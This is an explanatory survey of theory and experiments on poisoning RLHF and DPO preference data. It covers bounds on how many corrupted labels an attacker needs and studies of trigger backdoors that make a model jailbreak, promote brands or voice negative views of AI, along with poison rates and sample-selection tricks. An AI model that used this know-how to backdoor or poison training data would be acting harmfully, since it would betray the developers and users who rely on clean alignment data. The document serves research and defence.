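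For a defender, a lower bound on the number of corrupted comparisons needed to reach a chosen policy means that no attack with fewer changes can succeed. An upper bound shows that some attack of that size works, but a smaller one might work too.

With two possible responses the cost has an exact formula. Suppose $a$ labels favour A and $b$ favour B, and the attacker wants the policy to give B $t$ times as often as A, while the reference policy gives it $t_0$ times as often. The formula for the optimum then requires labels for B to outnumber labels for A by a factor of $s = (t/t_0)^{\beta}$. Reaching that ratio takes $as - b$ added labels or $(as-b)/(1+s)$ changed ones, rounded up. For an 80–20 split in favour of A, equal reference odds, and a target that gives B 90% of the time:

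| β | Required ratio of B to A | Labels to add | Labels to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 220 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 80 | 36 |

Doubling the existing labels doubles both costs. A target further from the reference policy also costs more, but this matters less as $\beta$ shrinks.

### Adding comparisons

Nika and colleagues extend the question to many prompts and a linear reward, $r = \phi\cdot\psi$, whose features $\psi$ have length at most 1. A quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi\|^2$, keeps the weights $\phi$ small during training. The attacker knows the existing $n$ comparisons, the reference policy and the training method.

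Their bounds follow from a limit on how much one added comparison can offset the existing gradient. At the target weights $\phi^\dagger$, the existing data and the penalty produce a gradient $\nabla L(\phi^\dagger)$ that pulls the weights away, and the added comparisons must cancel it. If the target reward gives an added comparison a gap of $u$ in favour of its winner, that comparison contributes $u/(1+e^u)$ along $\phi^\dagger$, which is never more than 0.278. The contribution is small when the gap is small, and also when the gap is large, because the model then already fits the label and the comparison's gradient is close to zero. Reaching $\phi^\dagger$ exactly therefore takes at least $\phi^\dagger\cdot\nabla L(\phi^\dagger)/0.278$ added comparisons.

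For RLHF without a KL penalty, the target must be a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, and the attacker wants it to beat every alternative by a margin $\epsilon'$. The upper bound is

$$\frac{2n+\lambda}{0.278}\; m\,\big(m + \|\hat\phi\|\big), \qquad m = \frac{\epsilon'\sqrt{SA}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the weights that the existing data produce, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the features separate the target from policies that differ from it on one prompt. The bound grows linearly with the existing data. Neither $\beta$ nor the reference policy appears in it, because this form of training uses neither. For a language model, $SA$ counts every possible pairing of a prompt with a response, so the bound is far too large to be of practical use.

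With a KL penalty, the attacker needs a reward equal to $\beta\log(\pi^\dagger/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt, where $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. If the reward model and a log-linear policy share the same features, the required weights are $\phi^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and reference policies. Writing $D$ for the distance between those parameters, the upper bound for single-turn prompts becomes

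$$\frac{\lambda\beta^2D^2 + 2n\beta D}{0.278}.$$

The second term comes from the existing comparisons, each of which contributes a gradient of length at most 2. When there are many, the bound is roughly proportional to $n$, $\beta$ and $D$. Nika and colleagues also give a bound in terms of the KL divergence between target and reference. They state it as linear in $n$, but the proof in their appendix ends with $n^2$, so the simpler bound above is safer to use.

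For DPO they prove bounds in both directions. With a small tolerance, the upper bound is close to

$$\frac{n\beta+\lambda}{0.278}\;\|\theta^\dagger-\hat\theta\|\,\big(3\|\theta^\dagger\| + \|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|\big),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the parameters that DPO would learn from the existing data. It grows with $n$ and $\beta$, and with the distance from the target to the policy that clean training would produce. Apart from rounding and the tolerance, the lower bound is

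$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.278} - n.$$

This bound falls as the existing dataset grows because it assumes the attacker's best case, in which every existing comparison already supports the target. With $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 10$, the bound is about $360 - n$, so it gives no guarantee once the dataset has about 360 comparisons.

### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for penalised RLHF and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy.

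The ratio depends heavily on the size of the existing dataset. With $\lambda = 1$, $D = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and shared features, DPO needs at least 4.6 times as many added comparisons as RLHF when the dataset already has 10 comparisons. With 100, the guaranteed factor is only 0.36, which no longer shows that DPO is harder to poison, and with 360 the guarantee disappears. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result requires a distant target or a small dataset. They consider this condition mild, but it seems severe for datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons.

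Using the same $\lambda$ for both methods is also a problem. In RLHF the quadratic penalty pulls the reward weights toward zero, while in DPO it pulls the policy's parameters toward the reference. Substituting $\phi = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward-fitting loss, but with $\lambda/\beta^2$ in place of $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same $\lambda$ therefore regularises DPO a hundred times as strongly, which explains DPO's apparent advantage in this setting. If a developer corrects for this and both methods share the same features, they learn the same policy and take the same number of corrupted comparisons to poison.

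The upper bounds also assume that, for any prompt, response and vector $z$, the attacker can find a second response whose features differ from the first by approximately $z$. This is a strong assumption, because a language model's features are thousands of numbers computed from text, and there may be no sensible text with the required values. A response that came close might be gibberish that a reviewer would notice. Without this ability, an attacker may need many more comparisons than the upper bounds, or may fail. The lower bound for DPO still holds, because restricting the attacker's options cannot reduce the number of comparisons needed.

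### Changing labels

An attacker who can only change labels is limited to the prompts and responses already in the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai prove a lower bound for this case, again for DPO with a log-linear policy.

Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data, evaluated at the target parameters. If it were zero, clean training would already produce the target. Each flip adds a fixed vector $\beta z$ to the gradient, where $z$ is the old winner's features minus the old loser's. Since features have length at most 1, this vector has length at most $2\beta$. For the target to become the optimum, the vectors from all $k$ flips must add up to $-g^\dagger$. A sum of $k$ such vectors cannot be longer than $2\beta k$, so

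$$k \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

If the attacker can leave a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ uncancelled, the numerator becomes $\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon$. A small leftover gradient ensures that the trained policy is close to the target, but a policy can also be close when the leftover gradient is larger, so the bound with $\varepsilon$ may not hold for every attack that gets close to the target.

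The bound can be exact in the two-response example. If the responses have opposite features of length 1 and there is no quadratic penalty, the bound is 35.5 flips at $\beta = 0.1$ and 70 at $\beta = 1$, which match the table's 36 and 70 after rounding to whole flips.

A smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, but it does not protect the developer unless the quadratic penalty dominates the gradient. The part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the data contains the same factor of $\beta$, so the factor cancels. A smaller $\beta$ also reduces the reward gaps that the target requires, so the example needs fewer flips at $\beta = 0.1$.

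The same argument works for data injection, since each added comparison also contributes a gradient no longer than $2\beta$. Yang, Xu and Lai describe Nika and colleagues as having shown that an attacker needs a number of added comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset, but the linear growth appears only in the upper bounds, which show that this many are enough. The gradient argument supports the claim that the attacker needs this many, because if the original dataset grows with comparisons similar to those already in it, $\|g^\dagger\|$ grows in proportion to $n$, and so does the number of corrupted comparisons needed to cancel it.

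Flips are less effective when their vectors point in different directions. Let $B$ be the length of the longest flip vector, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that no $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose $g^\dagger$ is ten times as long as the longest flip vector. If every flip could point the same way, 10 flips might be enough, but if all the vectors are perpendicular, the attacker needs at least 100. In a random set of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the largest overlap, $\mu$, was 0.81, which gives a minimum of 12 flips. In a set of the same size chosen for low overlap, $\mu$ was 0.26, which raises the minimum to 19. Because $\mu$ depends only on the most similar pair, two near-duplicates in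 a large dataset are enough to make this guarantee weak.

### Targets that flips cannot reach

A dataset of $n$ comparisons with one label each has only $2^n$ possible sets of labels, so flipping labels can produce at most $2^n$ policies. If the dataset has 100 labels on a single pair, only the number of labels for B matters, which leaves 101 possible policies. At $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference odds, 52 labels for B produce a policy that gives B 69% of the time, and 53 produce one that gives it 77% of the time, so an attacker cannot get 73% by flipping labels.

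Missing content in the data is a more important barrier. If the two responses in every comparison match on some feature, flipping labels cannot change that feature's weight, which stays at its reference value. Someone who can only change labels on comparisons about cooking therefore cannot teach a linear model anything about a feature that appears only in questions about drug interactions. An attacker who can add new comparisons doesn't face this limit. With either method, the policy must also be able to represent the target.

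Choosing a target close to the clean optimum usually shortens $g^\dagger$, but does not ensure that some set of flips can cancel it. Yang, Xu and Lai note that deciding whether any set can do so is NP-hard in general. Even with one feature, the attacker faces the subset-sum problem, because each flip contributes a number and the chosen numbers must add up to a particular total. If the available numbers are 3, 7, 12 and 20, the attacker can reach 19 (7 plus 12) but not 17. The number of subsets doubles with each additional comparison, and no known method solves every case efficiently.

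NP-hardness makes it difficult for a defender to compute the exact minimum number of flips needed to corrupt a particular dataset. It offers little protection against attackers, since they need only one workable set of flips, and a loose tolerance may make such a set easy to find. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, and many individual cases are easy.

Yang, Xu and Lai found workable flips in their experiments, but they built each target from a set of flips, so they knew in advance that it was reachable. In one test, they flipped 7 of 50 labels and retrained a log-linear model on fixed text features. The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as typical recovered policies were from their targets. The experiments do not show how often an attacker could reach a target they cared about.

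### Label changes that cancel out

Kusaka and colleagues study a linear reward model with fixed features and ask how much of a planned label change is necessary. Let $p_i$ be the share of labels for the first response in comparison $i$, and let $z_i$ be the difference in features between its two responses. The fitted weights $\phi$ satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i \sigma(\phi\cdot z_i)\,z_i.$$

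The labels enter this equation only through the sum on the left, which has one component per feature. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward and policy.

Suppose two comparisons have identical feature differences, and each has 80 labels for A and 20 for B. An attacker plans to change 30 labels from A to B in the first comparison and 10 from B to A in the second, for a total of 40 changes. The model fits a single reward gap to both pairs, and that gap depends on the total number of labels for B, which rises from 40 to 60. Changing any 20 labels from A to B would have the same effect on the reward.

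If the two comparisons had separate features, the attacker would have to match each total separately, and the plan would need all 40 changes. In general, the attacker can adjust $n$ shares, one per comparison, and must match at most $d$ totals, one per feature, so the attacker has slack when there are more comparisons than features.

To bound the minimum cost, write $\Delta$ for the list of planned changes in the shares, and $P\Delta$ for what remains after removing the part that has no effect on the feature totals. If cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the lower bound is

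$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty},$$

where the denominator is the largest single change in $P\Delta$. The upper bound is the smaller of $\|\Delta\|_1$ and $\|P\Delta\|_1$, provided that applying $P\Delta$ leaves every share between 0 and 1. In the illustration, $\Delta$ is 0.3 and −0.1, while $P\Delta$ is 0.1 and 0.1. Both bounds equal 0.2, or 20 labels.

If $P\Delta$ would push some share below 0 or above 1, the upper bound uses a blend of $P\Delta$ and the original plan. The weight on the original plan is $\alpha/(\alpha+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest overshoot and $\delta$ is the smallest distance from any share in the original plan to 0 or 1. With a single label per comparison, every share in the original plan is 0 or 1, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound does not guarantee any saving when there is an overshoot. On synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues still found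 savings once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one.

They also tested the idea on language models trained with DPO. They started with an existing attack that changes 5% of labels to make answers longer, then searched for a smaller set of changes with the same effect on the reward. They treated the model's initial features as fixed, although training changed the whole network.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in changed labels | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, reduced attack |
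|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features. But the savings are modest even with 52 comparisons per feature, and on HH-RLHF the reduced attack was always weaker than the original. With Phi-3.5-mini, the attack lost half its effect, so part of the 30% saving came from a less successful attack.

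Kusaka and colleagues conclude that reward models with more features are more robust to label flips. They prove that adding features cannot reduce the number of flips needed to produce the same reward function. Thin coverage is still a danger, because an attacker may care about only one weight that few comparisons help determine.

### Why larger datasets both raise and lower the cost

The two findings about dataset size come from different comparisons. Under the gradient bound, reaching the same target takes more corrupted labels in a larger dataset. Kusaka and colleagues compare two attacks on the same dataset and find that more redundancy leaves more room to improve on a wasteful attack.

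If the quadratic penalty is negligible, duplicating every comparison in a dataset doubles the minimum number of labels that must be changed to reach the chosen policy, while the share stays the same. Adding varied comparisons can reduce the share, but the number usually still rises. In the language-model experiments, the reduced attacks changed about 3,200 to 3,400 labels (4.3–4.6%) in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 5,600 to 6,400 (3.5–4.0%) in the larger HH-RLHF. The two attacks did not have identical targets, so these figures are only an illustration.

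A larger dataset weakens an attacker who can corrupt only a fixed number of labels, such as 1,000, because those labels become a smaller share of the data. A malicious labeler who does 1% of the work controls 1% of the labels at any dataset size, so whether they can reach the chosen policy depends on the share of labels they need to corrupt, not the number. Extra data also helps little against either attacker if it is unrelated to the target policy.

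### What remains unsettled for large neural networks

The theorems for log-linear policies rely on a convex loss with a single optimum, so an attacker who cancels the gradient at the target can be sure that training will end there. A neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, so cancelling the gradient at the target does not guarantee that training will reach it, or even that it is a minimum.

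Lower bounds are also harder to use. For any particular setting of the network's parameters, the flips must still cancel the gradient at that setting. But many settings produce nearly the same policy, and a defender would have to find the one that requires the fewest flips to get a guarantee.

Trainable features could let an attack succeed with far fewer corrupted comparisons. Kusaka and colleagues consider a worst case in which the features adapt so completely that the attacker has to match only one total instead of $d$. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that no attack on the target reward can succeed with fewer corrupted comparisons than this case requires. They call the bound conservative because such features may not exist and training may settle on a different reward that fits the labels equally well. It is still unknown where real networks fall between this case and the fixed-feature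 one.

Most of the other idealisations make attacks look easier than they are. Attackers rarely know the whole dataset, the features and the training method, and they can't adjust label shares continuously when each comparison has only one label. These limits make attacks harder but don't invalidate the lower bounds.

All these results concern one particular policy or reward function, but an attacker who wants longer answers or praise for a brand will accept any policy that shows the behaviour. The attacker therefore needs only enough corrupted comparisons to reach the easiest of those policies, which may be far fewer than it takes to reach the one a defender happens to check.

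## What have poisoning experiments on language models found?

Researchers test poisoning by corrupting part of a preference dataset, training a model on the dataset, and checking whether the model shows a chosen behaviour. Many of these attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a cue called the trigger. A general attack has no trigger and is meant to change the model's answers to all prompts.

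Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 showed that poisoning attacks work, but only tested models that are now obsolete and have at most 13 billion parameters. Tests from 2025 and 2026 covered more models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the results varied greatly between models.

### Changing labels

An attacker can change how a model writes just by reversing labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*, 2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF so that longer answers won more often, then trained LLaMA-7B with RLHF. They chose length because companies often charge by how much text a model produces. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts.

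The poisoned reward model scored the longer of two test responses higher in only 50% of pairs, versus 42% for the clean model. So the flips mostly removed a preference for short answers, which was enough to lengthen the policy's answers by about a third.

The attack slightly reduced ordinary performance. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, although the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point. When Wang and colleagues flipped the same number of labels but selected them less carefully, the attack was weaker and did more damage. Answers were longer on 57% of prompts, and 13.7% of answers were harmful. The stronger result assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and change any label, which a single labeler usually cannot do.

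Punctuation was much easier to change than length. When 5% of labels were flipped to favor responses with more exclamation marks, the rate at which these marks appeared in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The clean harmlessness labels probably depended little on punctuation, so they did little to counteract the flipped ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to attack reward models for simulated robots, Atari games, product recommendations and the safety of a language model. The goal was to make a chosen outcome score higher or lower than others. In many cases the attacks succeeded almost every time with 1–10% of labels flipped. For the language model, again LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% was enough, or roughly 90 of 30,000 labels.

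That figure is so much lower than 5% partly because the goal is narrower. To raise the score of a few chosen responses, an attacker has to change the reward only near those responses, where there may be few clean comparisons. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the language attack also had a significant effect on the policy after RLHF, but they ran that experiment only once. The best attack differed between domains, so an attacker could not rely on a single method.

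### Adding comparisons

Developers often train on public preference datasets, which outsiders may be able to contribute to. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attacker who adds comparisons to such a dataset but doesn't control training. The attacker's goal was to make the model mention one of six subjects, such as Coca Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 2,000 (4.6%) to part of HH-RLHF.

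The 3-billion-parameter reward model remained about 72% accurate on clean comparisons. But in 88% of HH-RLHF pairs, up from 22% without poisoning, it scored the kind of response the attacker wanted above the one labelers had originally preferred.

They then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy in three rounds. In each round the policy wrote 32 responses to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy was trained to imitate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the behaviour became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers. By this standard 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the twelve attacks aimed at favourable mentions produced them on at least 95% of test prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

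Whether an attack succeeded depended on the policy's starting point as well as on the reward model. All attacks succeeded when the policy produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. A threshold of this size makes sense under best-of-N, because the reward model can select the mention only if at least one sample contains it. With 32 samples, the chance of this is 82% when the policy produces the mention at a rate of 5.3%, but 15% at a rate of 0.5%.

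The policy reached that starting rate partly because the developers in this experiment also trained it to imitate the winning responses. When a clean reward model instead ranked the poisoned policy's responses, it selected few with the unwanted mention until most of the responses contained one. Using separate sources for the imitation data and the reward model's data therefore makes the attack much weaker.

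A successful attack of this kind may also be easy to notice, because a model that mentions Coca Cola in 95% of its answers will mention it even when the question has nothing to do with drinks.

### Corrupting the reward model takes less than corrupting the policy

Backdoors avoid that problem by leaving the model's ordinary answers unchanged. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious labeler who writes prompts, compares the model's responses, and wants a trigger that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. To simulate this, they altered a share of the 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, adding the trigger to the prompt and marking the harmful response as preferred. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

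The table gives the results for 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer response higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Does the policy have the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
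| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, more strongly |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 of them, lowered the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. The policy became vulnerable only when ten times as many comparisons were poisoned, and the larger model became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate. At every rate, the policies stayed as harmless as before on prompts without the trigger.

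The reward model's accuracy barely changes between 4% and 5% poisoning, yet the backdoor appears in the policy only at 5%. Accuracy reflects which response scores higher but not by how much, and the KL-penalised policy depends on the difference in scores. Rando and Tramèr found that more poisoning made the reward model favour harmful responses more confidently. The policy also has to produce harmful responses during reinforcement learning before they can be reinforced, and a policy that has learned to be harmless rarely does. The attacker cannot supply these responses because the policy generates its own, but more poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to produce them.

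A poisoned share of 3% was enough when reinforcement learning ran for two passes through the prompts instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, but then the backdoor worked mainly on that topic.

The attack depends on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts for reinforcement learning, because otherwise the policy would not encounter the trigger in training. The experiment also assumes that nobody checks the labels. Even so, Rando and Tramèr thought a real attacker probably could not poison 5% of the data. They suggested that RLHF resists small attacks because it must already tolerate frequent disagreement among labelers.

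### Backdoors and general attacks on DPO

DPO has no separate reward model that could weaken the attack. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same harmlessness data. A backdoor could work with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned if the attacker chose the most influential ones. If the attacker chose comparisons at random, it took 4–5%, about the same as in the RLHF experiment.

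GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers of the Llama 2 model were on a scale from 1 to 5, with the trigger present:

| Comparisons poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Influential, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Influential, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

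The 0.5% figure depends on long training. After two passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on this model, however the attacker chose them. After five passes, poisoning the influential 0.5% did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. A smaller $\beta$ also made the models more vulnerable.

The attacker can find the influential comparisons only by using a model already trained on the clean data. The selection also did not transfer well between models. The top 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and the top 0.5% for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

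Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF. Nika and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in theory, but for distant targets and small datasets. The experimental comparison is confounded because the two studies trained for different lengths of time and selected comparisons by different criteria. When comparisons are selected at random, DPO and RLHF look about equally vulnerable.

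General attacks needed far more corruption than backdoors. Even when targeting influential comparisons, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, which had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical. General attacks need more corruption because their false labels compete with clean labels on similar prompts. In the flu comparison with an 80–20 split, the attacker had to flip 30 labels in every 100 to produce a tie. A backdoor is an extreme case of thin coverage, because only the poisoned comparisons contain the trigger and no clean labels compete with theirs.

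This difference makes control over prompts important. A labeler who can choose between responses but not edit prompts cannot insert an unusual trigger, but can still try to tie a behaviour to something that already occurs in ordinary prompts. When Wang and colleagues tried this in a version of their experiment, they got longer answers on 70% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 54% of those without it. Harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, so the backdoor did not stay hidden.

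### PoisonBench: 22 models and eight scenarios

The results of the early studies were hard to compare because the studies used few models and different measures. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran the same backdoor attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The attacker could edit prompts and responses and swap labels, but only in the preference data.

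Four of the eight scenarios test content injection, in which the trigger is meant to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. These scenarios poison 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. The other four test alignment deterioration, in which the trigger is meant to make answers less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. These poison 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for each of those qualities.

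The effect of content injection varied widely across models. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B. When Yi was trained for five passes through the data instead of one, the increase was still below 10 points for the two subjects tested. The effect also varied by subject within a model. In Llama-3-8B, the trigger raised mentions of Trump by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by 6.

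But a low score does not prove that a model is robust. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger, the Tesla result for Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points. A paraphrase of the trigger could also set off a backdoor, though much less reliably. For the same model, helpfulness dropped by 48 points with the original wording and by 2 to 19 points with paraphrases.

Alignment deterioration was more consistent. Another reward model scored the answers, and clean models mostly got between 40 and 75 points. With the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points, and honesty by at most 12.

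Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like their clean versions. Llama-2-13B was an exception, with unprompted mentions of Starbucks up by about 16 percentage points. The trigger could also lower the general quality of an answer. On 100 test prompts, a judge rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 58% of the time. For the poisoned versions with the trigger, this fell to between 26% and 51%.

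Larger models were not reliably safer. The table gives the average effect of each kind of attack in percentage points or score points.

| Model | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 16 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 78 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54 | 33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67 | 20 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11 | 20 |
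| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 25 |

Model size has no consistent relationship with susceptibility to content injection. Larger models in each family lost more points under alignment deterioration, partly because they started with higher scores. The trigger removed nearly the same share of the helpfulness score from the smallest Qwen-2.5 model (78%) as from the 14-billion-parameter one (82%).

#### The share of poisoned data

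Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency $f$ of the wanted mention with

$$\ln f = a\,r + b.$$

Across three models and two subjects, $a$ ranged from 58 to 183, so each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by 1.8 to 6.2. The fits explained 71–99% of the variation in $\ln f$.

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but the formula predicts only a small change when the poisoned share is very small. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise mentions of Tesla by Qwen-1.5-14B from 0.064% of responses to 0.074%. Growth becomes dramatic only after several such increases in the poisoned share compound.

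The formula also fails at larger shares. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it predicts a frequency above 100% once the share passes 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts 6.5% at a share of 3%, where the main experiment measured 65%. If the odds of a mention rose exponentially, rather than its frequency, the frequency would at least level off below 100%. The odds do rise this way at the KL-penalised optimum if the reward gap grows in proportion to the share of poisoned data.

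#### The choice of training method

Changing the preference-learning method gave little protection. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2-7B, using alignment deterioration on HH-RLHF. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that pushes the gap between the two responses toward a fixed value. rDPO uses the loss that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed to correct for random flips. SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for length. SLiC-HF combines a margin between the responses with training to imitate the preferred one.

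| Method | Average drop with trigger | Average change without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO resisted the attack best, perhaps because its fixed target prevents the gap from growing without limit, but its behaviour without the trigger changed the most. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable, though its average drop is slightly smaller than DPO's. rDPO corrects for labels flipped at random, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stop a backdoor, whose labels are all wrong in the same direction.

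### Why a learned preference may not appear in the model's answers

Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) tested what a model learns about a pair of responses separately from what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, they poisoned 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting dataset with DPO. In each poisoned pair, the winning response expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for, and the losing response gave similar information without that view.

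| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the winner was more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers on new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned almost every poisoned preference, but neither expressed the negative view in most of its answers. Their scores on a benchmark of ordinary helpfulness rose by 1 and 18 percentage points, so a developer looking at this benchmark would have had a reason to keep the data.

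Wu, Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that DPO compares two responses and does not directly make the preferred one likely. Suppose a model answers a question about AI with the negative response 0.1% of the time, the neutral response from the same training pair 10% of the time, and other neutral responses 89.9% of the time. After DPO, these figures might be 0.2%, 0.1% and 99.7%. The model has learned the preference, because the negative response is now twice as probable as the neutral one it was paired with, but it still gives the negative response only once in 500 answers.

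The loss would be the same if the two probabilities had fallen to 0.02% and 0.01%, because it depends only on their ratio. Training would then have made the negative response rarer while teaching the model to prefer it. Comparisons between the negative response and the other neutral ones would prevent this, but the attacker would have to provide them, or the model would have to generalise from the pairs it has seen.

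Poor generalisation could also explain the difference. The figures of 98.7% and 99.6% come from pairs the models trained on, while 30% and 7% come from new prompts. A model could memorise which response won in each pair without learning a general preference for negative views of AI. Measuring its preferences on new pairs would show how much of the difference is due to each cause.

Imitation directly raises the probability of the attacker's response, so it does not leave the same freedom. When Fu and colleagues moved content injection from preference training to the earlier imitation stage, its average effect rose from 4 to 86 percentage points in Phi-2 and from 43 to 95 in Llama-3-8B. Wu, Hong and colleagues also used imitation in their main experiments, on other tasks and with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. With 2–10% of the data poisoned, their backdoors worked on 82–100% of new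 prompts.

The gap between preference and behaviour is not a dependable defence against poisoning. DPO transmitted the behaviour in several PoisonBench models, including 98% of the time for Starbucks in Qwen-1.5-14B. The 2026 test covered two models, with one run each.

### Ratings from live users

Attackers could also poison preference data through chat products, because anyone with an account can rate answers. Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that checking preference data would become harder if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users. Wu, Wang and colleagues add that an attacker could create fake accounts or compromise real ones. OpenAI has already used such feedback, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

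Rando and Tramèr's experiment comes closest to this situation because its attacker writes the prompt and judges the model's responses. If its 5% threshold held for user ratings, the attacker would need about 2,100 ratings in a dataset of 42,500 and 500,000 in a dataset of 10 million. The attack that flipped 0.3% of labels suggests that a narrower goal might require a much smaller share.

These calculations are speculative, because all seven experimental studies altered stored datasets instead of collecting ratings from a live product. Real users may rate only a small, unusual selection of answers, and a company may filter or reweight their ratings before training. The experiments show what poisoned comparisons can do to a model, but not how often anyone attempts such an attack.

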